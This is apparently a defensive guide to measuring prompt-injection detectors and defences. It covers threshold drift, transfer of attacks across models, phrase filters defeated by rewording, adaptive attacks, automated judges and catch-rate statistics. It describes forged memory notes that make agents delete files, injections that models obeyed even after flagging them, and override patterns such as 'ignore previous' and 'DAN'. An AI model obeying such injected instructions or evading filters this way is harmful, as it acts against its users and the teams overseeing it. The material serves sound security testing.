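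3. Set the threshold on one half of the store and measure the false-positive rate on the other. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) points out that choosing a 1% threshold on the same harmless texts used for the test favours the detector, because a deployed system has to fix its threshold in advance.
4. Keep a second store of labelled attacks, with some from every category that matters. In one of Shire and Kim's experiments, an attacker who controlled the model update made the classifier miss one category of harmful request, and neither the AUC check nor the estimated false-positive rate showed a problem. A small set of labelled harmful requests from each category did.
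5. After each update, run both stores at the old threshold before changing anything. Teams whose vendors update models without notice should also do this on a schedule.
6. If the ranking is still good, re-set the threshold and measure both rates again. If it has become worse, retrain or replace the detector.

Step 5 shows whether the detector is failing closed or open. Shire and Kim say a detector fails closed when its false-positive rate at least doubles, so it flags harmless messages it used to pass. It fails open when that rate falls to half or less, which makes it more permissive than the team intended.

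| Harmless messages flagged | Attacks flagged | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many more | More | Failing closed: scores have risen | Raise the threshold |
| Many fewer | Fewer | Failing open: scores have fallen | Lower the threshold |
| The same or more | Fewer | The ranking has got worse | Retrain or replace the detector |
| About the same | About the same | No sign of a fault | Rerun the attack probes to update the catch rate |

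Failing closed is easy to notice because customers complain or analysts fall behind, but failing open can look like an improvement. When the chat version of Mistral 7B moved from 0.1 to 0.2, false alarms almost disappeared, but detections also fell by half.

A drop in live alarms can mean a quiet week or a detector that is failing open, and running the detector on the stored messages shows which. If it still flags the same share of both stores, its threshold hasn't moved, and the drop probably comes from a change in traffic or attacks, or a fault in the logging. If it flags fewer of the stored messages, the detector has changed.

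## Testing whether a defence holds on another model and against reworded attacks

A defence includes the detector, which only flags an attack, and whatever makes the attack fail, such as instructions in the system prompt, training the model to ignore injected commands, and filters on the model's inputs and outputs. Published figures for a defence usually come from one or two models and one set of attacks, and can be far off for a different model or different attacks. Some defences that stopped 98% or 99% of a fixed attack set stopped fewer than 5% of the attacks that researchers wrote to beat them.

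### Competition attacks replayed on later models

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the public competition that produced the LLMail emails in Fomin's collection. In it, 839 people attacked a simulated email assistant by sending it emails. The organisers told them how the defences worked. An attack succeeded only if the email reached the assistant, got past the defences and made the assistant send a message its user hadn't asked for, with the right address and text. Fewer than 1% of the 371,000 attempts in the first phase met all these conditions.

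The competition ran on two models, Phi-3 and GPT-4o mini. Afterwards, the organisers replayed the attacks unchanged on four other models and counted how often each made the unauthorised tool call.

| Model | LLMail-Inject attacks that succeeded | Success rate on older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0% to 22%, depending on the benchmark |
| GPT-5 mini | 47% | – |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 32% | Under 5% |
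| GPT-5, high reasoning | 22.8% | At most 0.2% |

SecAlign is a form of safety training that uses pairs of replies, one that obeys an injected instruction and one that ignores it, to teach the model to prefer the second. A buyer who saw only the older figure would expect about one attack in 20 to work, but nearly one in three of these attacks worked.

The older benchmarks contain between 100 and 1,000 attacks built from a few templates, so a model can learn to resist the templates. The two columns also differ in how researchers chose the attacks. In the first phase, only about 11% of submissions got either original model to call the email tool. A 58% success rate on GPT-4o therefore suggests that the organisers mostly replayed attacks that had already worked. If so, the left-hand column is closer to a transfer rate than to an attack success rate, and part of the gap comes from that selection.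 The replay also left out the model that Meta trained to produce SecAlign, so we can't tell from it how much the training helped.

Some of the attacks also worked on other tasks. On GPT-4o, 37% worked after the organisers turned the email assistant into a coding agent. When a language model rewrote the attacks for new goals, 28% made the assistant upload a file and 45% made it delete calendar entries. The organisers also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks from a list of the winners' techniques. These succeeded 18% of the time on GPT-5.4 mini and 2% on GPT-5.2, though nobody revised the ones that failed.

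Short anti-injection instructions in the prompt can change such figures a lot. *CounterSteer* (2026) replayed first-phase submissions from a prompt-injection challenge, apparently this one, on models they weren't written for. The attacks succeeded 7.0% of the time with the scenario's two anti-injection instructions in place and 25.4% without them. Either instruction alone reduced the success rate nearly as much as both. Attacks that relied on encoding or obfuscation, which help against a detector, succeeded only about 0.4% of the time.

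### Prompt defences that worked on particular models

A defensive instruction is easy to copy to another system but may not have the same effect there. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) tested agents that manage files and keep notes in long-term memory. An attacker plants a forged note telling the agent to delete the files, and the attack succeeds if the agent issues the delete command. A prompt defence that Leong calls a verification protocol cut the success rate on GPT-4.1 mini from 100% to 1%, and brought it to 0% on GPT-5.1, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

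Leong still concludes that a team has to validate a prompt defence separately on each model. The most striking support would be an earlier comparison in which one defence fixed GPT-4.1 mini but barely helped GPT-5.1, while another did the reverse. Leong couldn't find the trial logs for that comparison and says the paper doesn't rely on it, so others shouldn't rely on it either. The study first appeared in August 2026, and its October revision withdraws several other claims, including a total trial count that no surviving log reproduces.

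The results with logs make the same case less neatly. GPT-5.5 never obeyed a forged note full of urgent, official-looking markers, but it obeyed a calm request without any claim of authority 84% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted three of four rewordings and fell for the other 69.3% of the time. A probe set that contained only the loud version would have rated both models safe. (The system prompt in these tests didn't forbid deletion. Under one that did, GPT-5.5 deleted nothing in 500 trials with a different set of attacks.)

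Leong also ran an automated attacker that kept rewriting its messages. Within 50 queries, it found a version that beat GPT-4.1 mini's strongest single prompt defence every time. Against Claude Sonnet 5, a similar attacker failed in all 900 queries. The two runs used different models for the rewriting, so they aren't a fair comparison of the targets. Sonnet 5 had also resisted the original attack without any added defence.

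Smaller tests suggest the same. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that a defence based on paraphrasing gave very different results on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but it used only 20 prompts per model. Nguyen and colleagues found more consistent protection from delimiters, which mark where outside content begins and ends. Delimiters lowered attack success on all five models tested, but the drop in task completion varied by model and reached 18.3 percentage points in at least one case.

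A defence can also look strong because it breaks the assistant. One of the LLMail-Inject defences, spotlighting, wraps emails in special markers and replaces the spaces between words with a random string. When Phi-3 had several emails to read, it resisted almost every attack under spotlighting, but Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that it couldn't process the formatting. Leong found a similar problem in the test set-up. When the conversation ended with the tool's output, Gemini 3 Flash Preview carried out none of 50 deletions that the user had authorised, so its 0% attack success rate in that arrangement isn't evidence of resistance. Anyone who moves a defence to a new model should check that the defended system still performs the action the attack asks for when the request is legitimate.

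### How a phrase filter coped with rewording

In the companion to the rule study, Maiorano measured how rewording attacks affects a filter. The targets were four small servers that imitate a chatbot without running a language model. The first had no defences. The second refused any message that matched one of eight patterns, such as "DAN" or "ignore previous". The third had only usage limits, which capped reply length and allowed only one model name and at most five requests a second. The fourth had the filter and the limits, plus a login for its tools and a scrubber for leaked credentials.

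Maiorano sent the 17 fixed probes to each server and counted findings, meaning pieces of evidence that a weakness was present. The undefended server produced 40 findings, the one with the filter 25, the one with usage limits 6, and the one with the full set of defences none. The filter alone removed every finding about jailbreaks and system-prompt leaks.

The usage limits also seemed to stop jailbreaks, which they weren't designed to do. The probes had arrived in quick succession from one address, so the limit of five requests a second blocked them. It would not have blocked an attacker who sent one message a minute.

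For the rewording test, Maiorano used a larger set of 60 attack templates and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to reword each one five times without using its trigger words. Software then sent the messages slowly enough to stay under the rate limit.

| Defence | Attack | Originals blocked | Rewordings blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase filter | Jailbreak | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Phrase filter | System-prompt extraction | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |
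| Usage limits | All five categories | 0 of 60 (0%) | 0 of 300 (0%) |

The filter's block rate fell by 15 percentage points on jailbreaks and by 25 on system-prompt extraction. The usage limits had blocked nothing even before the rewording, so this test doesn't support Maiorano's statement that they resisted it, although a limit on the number of requests does ignore wording.

Even before any rewording, the filter blocked only 4 of the 20 jailbreaks in the larger set. It had eliminated all findings from the six fixed jailbreak probes, but its patterns describe the tricks in those probes. The further drop from 20% to 5% after rewording is real but rests on few cases. Maiorano's significance tests treat five rewordings of one template as five independent attacks, and the 25-point fall comes entirely from two blocked originals. The instruction to avoid trigger words also made the result almost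 inevitable for a filter that looks for them.

Maiorano also tested a fifth target, the real Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the same filter. The block rates were exactly the same, and Maiorano concludes that Gemini's own safety training added nothing measurable on these probes. However, the test counted a message as blocked only if the reply contained the filter's stock refusal or the server returned an error code. If Gemini refused in its own words, the test would have recorded a failure to block, just as if Gemini had complied.

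### Extra layers help with some attacks more than others

An old set of measurements shows how unevenly layers of protection can help. NVIDIA's *LLM Vulnerability Scanning*, an undated page in the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails library, reports garak scans of a sample chatbot on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. NVIDIA first added general instructions to the prompt, then scripted refusals of unwanted topics, then a check in which a model reviews the input and output. For six of the twelve garak modules, the table gives the share of attacks that failed.

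| Attack type | No protection | Instructions | Plus scripted refusals | Plus input and output checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN and similar role-play | 27.3% | 40.7% | 61.3% | 52.7% |
| Completing offensive words | 92.8% | 69.5% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Known malicious signatures | 4.0% | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Requests for malware | 50.2% | 92.2% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Attacks devised by Riley Goodside | 32.2% | 32.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
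| Encoded text | 90.3% | 98.2% | 100% | 100% |

The instructions nearly eliminated one weakness, did nothing for another and made a third worse. On DAN prompts, the full set of layers did worse than the set without input and output checks, perhaps because the model's replies vary from run to run. An average over all the modules would not show that almost half the DAN attacks still worked. NVIDIA didn't test whether the layers blocked legitimate requests. The model is several generations old, so the figures are useful only as evidence that a team has to look at each attack type separately.

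LLMail-Inject provides better evidence that stacking defences helps. The organisers calculated that, on GPT-4o mini, in the level where the attack had to steal a figure from another email, 60% of teams eventually beat a text classifier, 53% beat spotlighting, 44% beat an activation classifier and 32% beat a language model acting as a judge. With all four defences together, 17% succeeded. If the defences had failed independently, only about 4% would have done so (0.60 × 0.53 × 0.44 × 0.32). Multiplying the failure rates overstates the protection because a team that can beat one layer is more likely to beat the next.

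Part of the benefit arises because attacks mild enough to pass as ordinary mail are less likely to persuade the model. Emails that a detector flagged got the model to call the tool in about 19% of cases, compared with 4% for emails that no detector flagged.

In a second phase, the organisers strengthened every defence and blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks, and nobody beat all the defences combined on GPT-4o mini. The organisers made so many changes at once that they can't tell which one mattered. The attacks also became harder to detect. The original text classifier caught 60.4% of the working attacks from the first phase and 42.5% of those from the second. The judge's detection rate fell from 99.4% to 96.5%, so the share of attacks it missed was nearly six times as large.

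### Why fixed probes give only a lower bound

Suppose that attack *a* succeeds against a defended system with probability s(*a*). An attacker who keeps trying wants the attack with the highest s(*a*) of all possible attacks, and that highest value measures how weak the defence is. A probe set contains only a few of these attacks, so the highest s(*a*) among its probes is a lower bound on the weakness. Adding probes can raise this bound but never lower it.

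Finding zero successful attacks in a test doesn't set an upper limit on the success rate of all possible attacks, because nobody has a full list of them to sample from. Random sampling does work for a team's own unsent probes. The average success rate over a probe set is neither an upper nor a lower bound. It may be higher than ordinary attackers achieve if the probes are unusually good, and still far below what one determined attacker could reach.

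Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, measured how low the bound can be. They collected prompt injections from web pages that a deployed browser agent had visited and replayed each one, with its original wording, on seven models. If an injection failed, software revised it based on the agent's behaviour, for up to 64 attempts in all. The percentages below are shares of 1,024 tasks. The last column covers only attacks that tried to change something in an application rather than alter the agent's answer.

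| Model | Injection as found | After revision | After revision, attacks that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 91.4% |

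The fixed injections also rank the models incorrectly. GPT-5.5 resisted them best and Sonnet 5 was in the middle, but Sonnet 5 was clearly the most resistant to the revised injections. Kimi K2 looked nearly as safe as GPT-5.5 against the fixed injections but was the weakest of the seven against the revised ones. Some of the rise in attack success comes from having 64 tries instead of one, but retrying injections that start at a 0.5% success rate can't plausibly explain most of it.

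Sonnet 5 withstood 900 queries from Leong's attacker, but a better attacker with a wider choice of goals succeeded against it on nearly a third of tasks. The revised attacks also succeeded against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Haiku 4.5 on most tasks, which supports the warning in *Heads of Security* that these models' resistance to its injections didn't prove they were robust.

Being able to spot an attack didn't protect the models much either. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that injection as an attack when Chen and colleagues asked it to classify the page. A model's score as a detector is therefore not a reliable measure of its resistance as an agent.

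### Published defences against attackers who adapt

The most thorough test of published defences is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences, whose reported attack success rates were mostly near zero. Against most of the 12, the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

| Defence | Type | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adapted attacks that succeeded |
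|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching | Prompt | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Safety training | 2% | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Safety training | – | 100% |
| ProtectAI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter | – | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | – | 71% |
| MELON | Second run without the user's request | – | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

SecAlign now has three attack success rates, each valid for a different kind of attacker. Attackers who copy old templates succeed 2% of the time, as measured on a fixed benchmark. Those who reuse good attacks from elsewhere succeed 32% of the time, as measured with competition emails written for other models. Those who work on attacking SecAlign itself until they succeed reach 96%.

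Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much effort it would take. Against the filters, their software could also see the detector's confidence score after each try, which a real attacker usually can't. They tested each defence in its own setting, so the table can't be used to rank them. But people still did better than the automated search. More than 500 people took part in a related contest and together beat every scenario, while the search beat only 69% of the ones that both attempted.

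Nasr and colleagues also report that combining several filters didn't stop their attacks, which seems to conflict with the second phase of LLMail-Inject. The results probably differ because the LLMail-Inject participants couldn't see the assistant's replies and faced a stack that included a language model as judge, whereas most of the filters Nasr and colleagues tested were small text classifiers. The competition result is evidence about outsiders with limited feedback and a few weeks to work, and it would be rash to extend it to an attacker with a copy of the whole stack.

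Newer models have changed the size of the effect but not its direction:

- *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that the most robust model it tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries, and 66% at the largest budget.
- In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), adapting the attack raised its success against one defence for computer-using agents from 36.9% to 69.8%. The largest gains came where the fixed attack had done badly, which is where a team would have felt safest.
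- Ready-made templates almost never worked on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, while tree searches succeeded in between 5% and 9% of attempts.

Short tests mislead in the same way as small ones. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran automated attacks for up to 500 rounds against defences that depend on the model's own judgement. The strongest held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed almost completely, so a team that stopped after 200 rounds would have reported success.

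### Checks that don't depend on the model

In the same study, a filter on the system's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, while every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. Ordinary software that inspects an output or an action makes the same decision whichever model produced it, so its test results should transfer to a new model better than those of a defensive prompt. A team still has to confirm that every output passes through the check and that the check covers what the new model might do.

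There is less evidence here from attackers who adapt to the defence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent may make. The standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and the adapted one 2.6%. The paper cautions that, because it tested one weak attack on one weak model, the results may reflect the attack more than the defence.

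Leong built a check of this kind for the file-managing agent. It rejected all 750 forged or altered memory records, and no file outside the permitted folder disappeared in 1,350 trials. As Leong points out, these trials test whether fixed rules work correctly, so the results don't estimate how well the check would resist a clever attacker. When an agent already had valid permission to delete files in a folder, an attacker's instruction got it to delete files there in 31 of 42 trials. The rules could verify that the deletion was allowed, but not whether the user wanted it.

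### Fixed probes as regression tests

People who defend fixed probes usually say that they are meant for regression testing (repeating old tests after every change to check that nothing has stopped working), not for proving robustness. This is a good reason to keep them. Fixed probes take little effort to run and are identical each time, so a different result points to a change in the system or to chance, and repeated runs can separate the two.

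Vendors make such changes without notice. Leong sent the same attacks to GPT-4.1 under the same model name, and they succeeded in 16 of 74 trials on one version of the vendor's back end and 1 of 126 on another. An attacker that rewrites its messages on every run would be poorly suited to detecting this, because the attacks would change along with the model.

Fixed probes also resemble many real attacks, since a few dozen templates account for nearly all the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found by searching for known phrases. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers, and a fixed set of probes is a reasonable way to test whether a filter stops them.

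The argument fails if the probe set can't reveal a loss of protection. A probe that fails against the new model even with the defence switched off no longer tests the defence. If this is true of every probe, the results would be the same with the filter deleted. After each model update, a team should run the set with and without the defence and record which probes succeed only when it is off. It should also keep several rewordings of each probe, because Maiorano's phrase filter would keep passing a nightly test on the six fixed jailbreaks even though 95% of the reworded ones got past it.

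Once the team has repaired the defence against a probe, that probe is no longer a held-out attack, so the team also needs new attacks from people or software trying to beat the current defence. The team still needs to keep the old probes, because a model update can bring back a weakness that an earlier update removed. For instance, the forged-memory attack never worked on GPT-5.2 in July 2026, but it worked 24% of the time in mid-August and 9% of the time two days later.

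## Running a transfer test and deciding on the result

In a transfer test, a team runs the same attacks on several models, records which attacks succeed and which the detection rule flags, and compares the results with a standard it chose beforehand. Preparing the test takes longer than running the attacks. A team that skips the preparation can finish in an afternoon, but its catch rate will be too unreliable to act on.

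### Writing the claim and freezing the rule

The team starts by writing down a claim that the test could prove wrong. For the furniture retailer's support assistant, the claim might be that, on the current production version, the rule flags at least 70% of the attacks that succeed within five tries and at most 0.1% of ordinary customer messages. With 20,000 messages a day, that is at most 20 false alarms, which one analyst can read. A claim such as "Our rules cover prompt injection" can't be tested, because no result would contradict it.

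The claim needs this much detail because an attack success rate is an estimate of a probability that depends on what counts as success, the attacker's goals, and what the attacker can do, including how often they can try (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Comparison requires valid measurement*). If the claim leaves any of these open, two testers can get different rates from the same system and both be right. The retailer might count an attack as successful if the assistant issues a refund that company policy forbids or reveals another customer's data.

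The team then freezes everything that could change the result: the rule, its threshold, the converted query that the log system runs, the model version, and the judge (the software that decides whether an attack worked) with its instructions. It stores a hash of each file.

### Four collections of text

| Collection | Contents | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned probes | The probes that the team wrote the rule from | The rule isn't working at all, perhaps because production logs have another format |
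| Held-out attacks | Attacks from sources that nobody consulted for the rule | The rule recognises its own examples and little else |
| Paraphrases | Several rewordings of each attack | The rule depends on particular phrases |
| Harmless traffic | Real customer messages, plus harmless texts that resemble attacks | The rule will raise too many false alarms |

Testers should read the attacks before using them, because public collections contain requests that a model may reasonably grant. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts that an earlier jailbreak comparison had treated as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. They judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless. Answering the harmless prompts raises a model's attack success rate, even though it isn't a failure.

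### Running the attacks

The team runs the attacks on an isolated copy of the production system, with the same system prompt, tools, filters and logging, but with fictional customers and a payment service that moves no money. They have to clear the copy's memory after each attempt, or an instruction planted there by one probe could make a later probe succeed. The team should also get the vendor's permission. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, left out closed models partly because submitting harmful queries often led to suspended accounts.

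The team runs every attack several times on each of the four models in its panel, both with the defence off and with it on. The runs with the defence off show which attacks work, and the runs with it on show which still do. If a rule only raises alarms, it doesn't affect the model's replies, so one set of runs is enough. If it blocks messages, the team has to calculate the catch rate from the runs with the defence off, because a blocked attack can't succeed. Alternating small batches of off and on runs helps, because an unannounced vendor update halfway through would affect both about equally.

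A test with 400 attacks, four models, five runs and two settings takes 16,000 requests. A team with a smaller quota should keep all five runs on the production model and do fewer on the others.

The software also has to record errors separately from failed attacks. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports a study in which four AI models each attacked an identical server 100 times. The server hosted Juice Shop and two other vulnerable services. Claude Sonnet 4 fully exploited it in 61 runs, but overloads in Anthropic's service cut short the other 39. Its success rate is 61% if those runs count as failures and 100% if they are excluded. The other models succeeded in 85, 56 and 25 runs. A single run of the model that succeeded 56 times would have had only slightly better than an even chance of showing that it could break in.

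### How often automatic verdicts are wrong

For some attacks, the team doesn't need a judge because ordinary software can check whether the payment service received a refund request or whether a reply contains a secret string the team planted. Other attacks require the team to judge success from the wording of the reply, and automatic judges have been unreliable at this.

In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) ran garak and three other scanners on four models and labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand. In the worst case, a scanner misjudged 37% of successful attacks. Some errors had trivial causes. One keyword judge treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, although the model had said it was willing to produce unethical content. Another searched for "ANTI-DAN:", but the reply contained "ANTI-DAN" without the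 colon. A language model acting as judge classed half of a reply as harmful but ruled the attack a failure because the other half was a refusal.

Judges that used a language model were more reliable in that comparison, but more recent evidence doesn't support a general preference for them. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 replies. A classifier trained for the task recognised 97% of the harmful replies, but 16.5% of the replies it flagged were harmless. Three small language models, each given a short grading instruction, rarely flagged a harmless reply but recognised only 6%, 17% and 65% of the harmful ones. Gao didn't tune the instructions or test any large commercial model, so better judges surely exist. Putting a polite refusal in front of an otherwise unchanged harmful text also flipped between 39% and 88% of the small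 models' correct verdicts.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* is more pessimistic. It compared four published judges with human labels and found that they did little better than chance. However, people labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already called harmful, so the test left out most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result describes contested replies. The study's counts also suggest that the judge that did the selecting was usually wrong, since people rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 replies harmful, or 22%. (The text gives the percentages the other way round.)

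Taking a vote among several judges does not reliably fix this and is no substitute for reading replies. In the same study, the judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, and when all the others misjudged a reply, the remaining judge usually did too.

Randomness in the judge's verdicts is another source of error. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, counted a jailbreak as successful only if the judge labelled it harmful ten times in a row. Success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. They didn't fall when the judge's temperature was zero, so the whole drop came from randomness in its verdicts. The set had only ten prompts, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Setting the judge's temperature to zero is an easy way to make its verdicts consistent, though not necessarily correct.

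### Correcting the success rate

Suppose a judge recognises a share *t* of the real successes and wrongly flags a share *f* of the failures. If the true success rate is *s*, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rate will average *t·s* + *f·*(1 − *s*). Solving for *s* gives

*s* = (measured rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

Gao's figures for the trained classifier imply that *t* is about 97% and *f* about 16%. On a robust system where 2% of attempts succeed, this judge would label about 18% as successes. Gao suggests multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, which was 83.5%. That would give about 15%, more than seven times the true rate. The precision came from a collection in which nearly half the replies were harmful, so it doesn't apply where successes are rare.

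The formula gives the right answer only if *t* and *f* are accurate for these replies. When successes are rare, a small error in *f* causes a large relative error in the result, so reading the replies is safer than correcting for the judge's errors.

Kraishan (2026) provides a good model for this in *Same Name, Different Server*, a study that scanned the code of 14,353 tool servers for security weaknesses. Kraishan checked 42 findings from each of seven categories against written rules and read 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing. Between 17% and 93% of the checked findings were real, depending on the category, and two of the 120 unflagged files had a real problem. One person did all the labelling, and a second reader would have shown how much depended on that person's judgement.

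For a transfer test, a person should read every reply that the judge called a success on the production model, since there will usually be few, and a random sample of those it called failures. For example, if the judge calls 30 of 500 replies successes, and a reader finds two real successes among 100 randomly chosen failures, the estimate for all 470 failures is about nine missed successes. The 95% interval is 3 to 33, so the judge may have missed as many successes as it found. Each model needs its own sample, because a judge can be good at assessing one model's style of reply and bad at assessing another's.

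### Four possible outcomes

Each attack either succeeds or fails, and the rule either fires or does not. The table continues the invented example of 100 probes, of which 15 succeed on production model B.

| | Rule fires | Rule is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds on B | 11: harm, with a warning | 4: harm, with no warning |
| Attack fails on B | 45: a warning, but no harm | 40: neither |

Only the four successful attacks that the rule does not flag are a gap in monitoring. The rule also does not flag 40 failed attacks, but a rule for them would protect nothing today. The 11 successful attacks that the rule flags still do harm if the alarm arrives after the refund has gone out, so they need a second control, such as approval by a person.

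In this example, 45 of the 56 alarms concern attacks that failed. These alarms can be useful, though some teams would treat them as noise. People who attack a system seldom stop after one message, so an analyst can use an alarm on a failed attempt to identify an account to investigate. The same account may have sent one of the four attacks that the rule can't detect. A failed attempt may also succeed on a later try. These arguments are weaker for a system that receives thousands of clumsy attempts a day, where it makes more sense to raise an alarm only after several attempts from one account.

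### Reading 90% and 73%

Suppose the team wrote its rule after reading the 40 attacks that work on sandbox model A. The rule flags 36 of them, a catch rate of 90%. It flags 11 of 15 on B, or 73%.

The 95% Wilson interval for a share *p* of *n* cases is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*·√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

This gives about 77–96% for A and 48–89% for B. The catch rate on B could be well below the 70% that the retailer's claim requires, or well above it. The intervals also overlap, so the fall from 90% to 73% may be due to chance.

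The two groups of attacks overlap, because 12 attacks work on both models. The rule reads only the input, so it treats each of these 12 the same way in both tests. Any difference between the catch rates must come from the 28 attacks that work only on A and the three that work only on B. Suppose the rule flags 11 of the 12 shared attacks, 25 of the 28 and none of the three. Then three of the four attacks it misses on B are ones the team never saw succeed in its sandbox.

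The totals would be the same if the rule flagged every probe that works on only one model (28 on one, three on the other) but only eight of the 12 that work on both. The team could then have found all the missed attacks in the sandbox, because they work on both models. The catch rates are 90% and 73% in either case, so the team has to check the identifiers of the missed probes to tell which case it has.

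Standard tests for comparing two percentages don't apply here because they assume independent samples. The team can instead draw 100 probes at random from its 100, with repeats allowed, and recalculate both catch rates and their difference. After doing this several thousand times, it can take the middle 95% of the differences as an interval that accounts for the shared attacks. A rough formula for this interval gives a range of −5 to 38 points for the 17-point difference in the first arrangement, and 2 to 32 points in the second.

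Neither catch rate is a held-out result, because the team read 12 of the 15 attacks that work on B while writing the rule. In the first arrangement, the rule missed all three of the others. That is a bad sign, but three attacks are too few to settle anything, since zero out of three is compatible with a catch rate of up to 56%. The team needs the held-out collection to measure how well the rule catches new attacks.

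To measure a catch rate near 73% to within 10 points either way, the team needs about 75 successful attacks on B, or about 500 probes if 15% succeed. Telling 73% apart from 90% reliably takes about 80 successes on each model. If the true catch rate is 73%, confirming the retailer's claim would take more than 700 successes, because the lower end of the interval must be above 70%. A rule that caught 30 of 35 successes would pass without further testing, with an interval of 71–94%. Improving a mediocre rule is usually less work than proving that it just meets the standard.

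### Rare successes, zero counts and copies of one attack

A test that runs each attack five times misses about a third of the attacks that work one time in five. The table gives the chance of seeing at least one success, assuming the runs are independent.

| Success rate per try | 1 run | 5 runs | 14 runs | 60 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 96% | over 99% |
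| 5% | 5% | 23% | 51% | 95% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 13% | 45% |

Running 100 probes 60 times each on every model costs too much for most teams. A cheaper plan is to run every probe five times, then run the probes that would do the most damage 14 or more times.

In their study of jailbreak benchmarks, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plainly harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2. With one answer per request, none counted as a success, whether judged by keywords or by a language model. With 100 answers per request, all 50 counted as successes when judged by keywords, and half did when judged by the language model.

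Some of that increase may be judging error, because more repeats also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100, then 100 harmless replies to the same request have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. Judging therefore needs to be more accurate as the number of repeats grows. When an attack appears to succeed only once or twice in many runs, a person should read those replies before the team counts the attack as a success.

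A count of zero also needs an interval. If none of 50 attempts succeeds, the true rate could still be about 6%, since a 6% rate would produce 50 failures in a row about one time in 20. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. (The stricter two-sided Wilson interval goes up to 7%.) Likewise, if a detector raises no alarms on 50 harmless messages, its false-positive rate could still be about 6%, which would mean 1,200 false alarms a day for the retailer. To support its limit of 0.1%, the team needs about 3,000 harmless messages without an alarm, or more messages if it expects a few alarms.

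All of these calculations assume distinct attacks. Suppose eight of the 15 successes on B are versions of one role-play template, and the rule flags all eight because they contain the same sentence, but only three of the other seven. If the team counts that template once, the catch rate is 4 of 8, or 50%, instead of 73%. It is best to report both figures and the number of templates. When the team resamples its probes to calculate an interval, it should draw whole templates, so that versions of the same attack stay together.

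### Comparing success rates across studies

Published success rates rarely show whether a team's 15% is good. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that reported success rates of 31% and 89% for two jailbreak methods on the same Llama 2 model. The first method got one reply per request. The second asked the plain question eight times under each of 49 sampling settings and counted the best of the 392 replies. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

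They then sent plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature. This succeeded for 83% of the prompts. In an earlier comparison, which used a different judge, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on that model.

Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number of tries can reverse a ranking. A method that rewrites the request led one that hides it in layers of fiction by 32 points when the rewriting method had up to 25 tries and the other had one. When both had at most five, the rewriting method trailed by 50 points. The researchers had also cut the number of separate searches the rewriting method could make, so the limit on tries may not explain the whole change.

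A judge whose error rates differ between two systems can also make them look different when attacks succeed equally often on both. In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' worked examples, attacks succeed half the time on both systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. On the first system, the judge recognises 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes. On the second, it recognises 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures.

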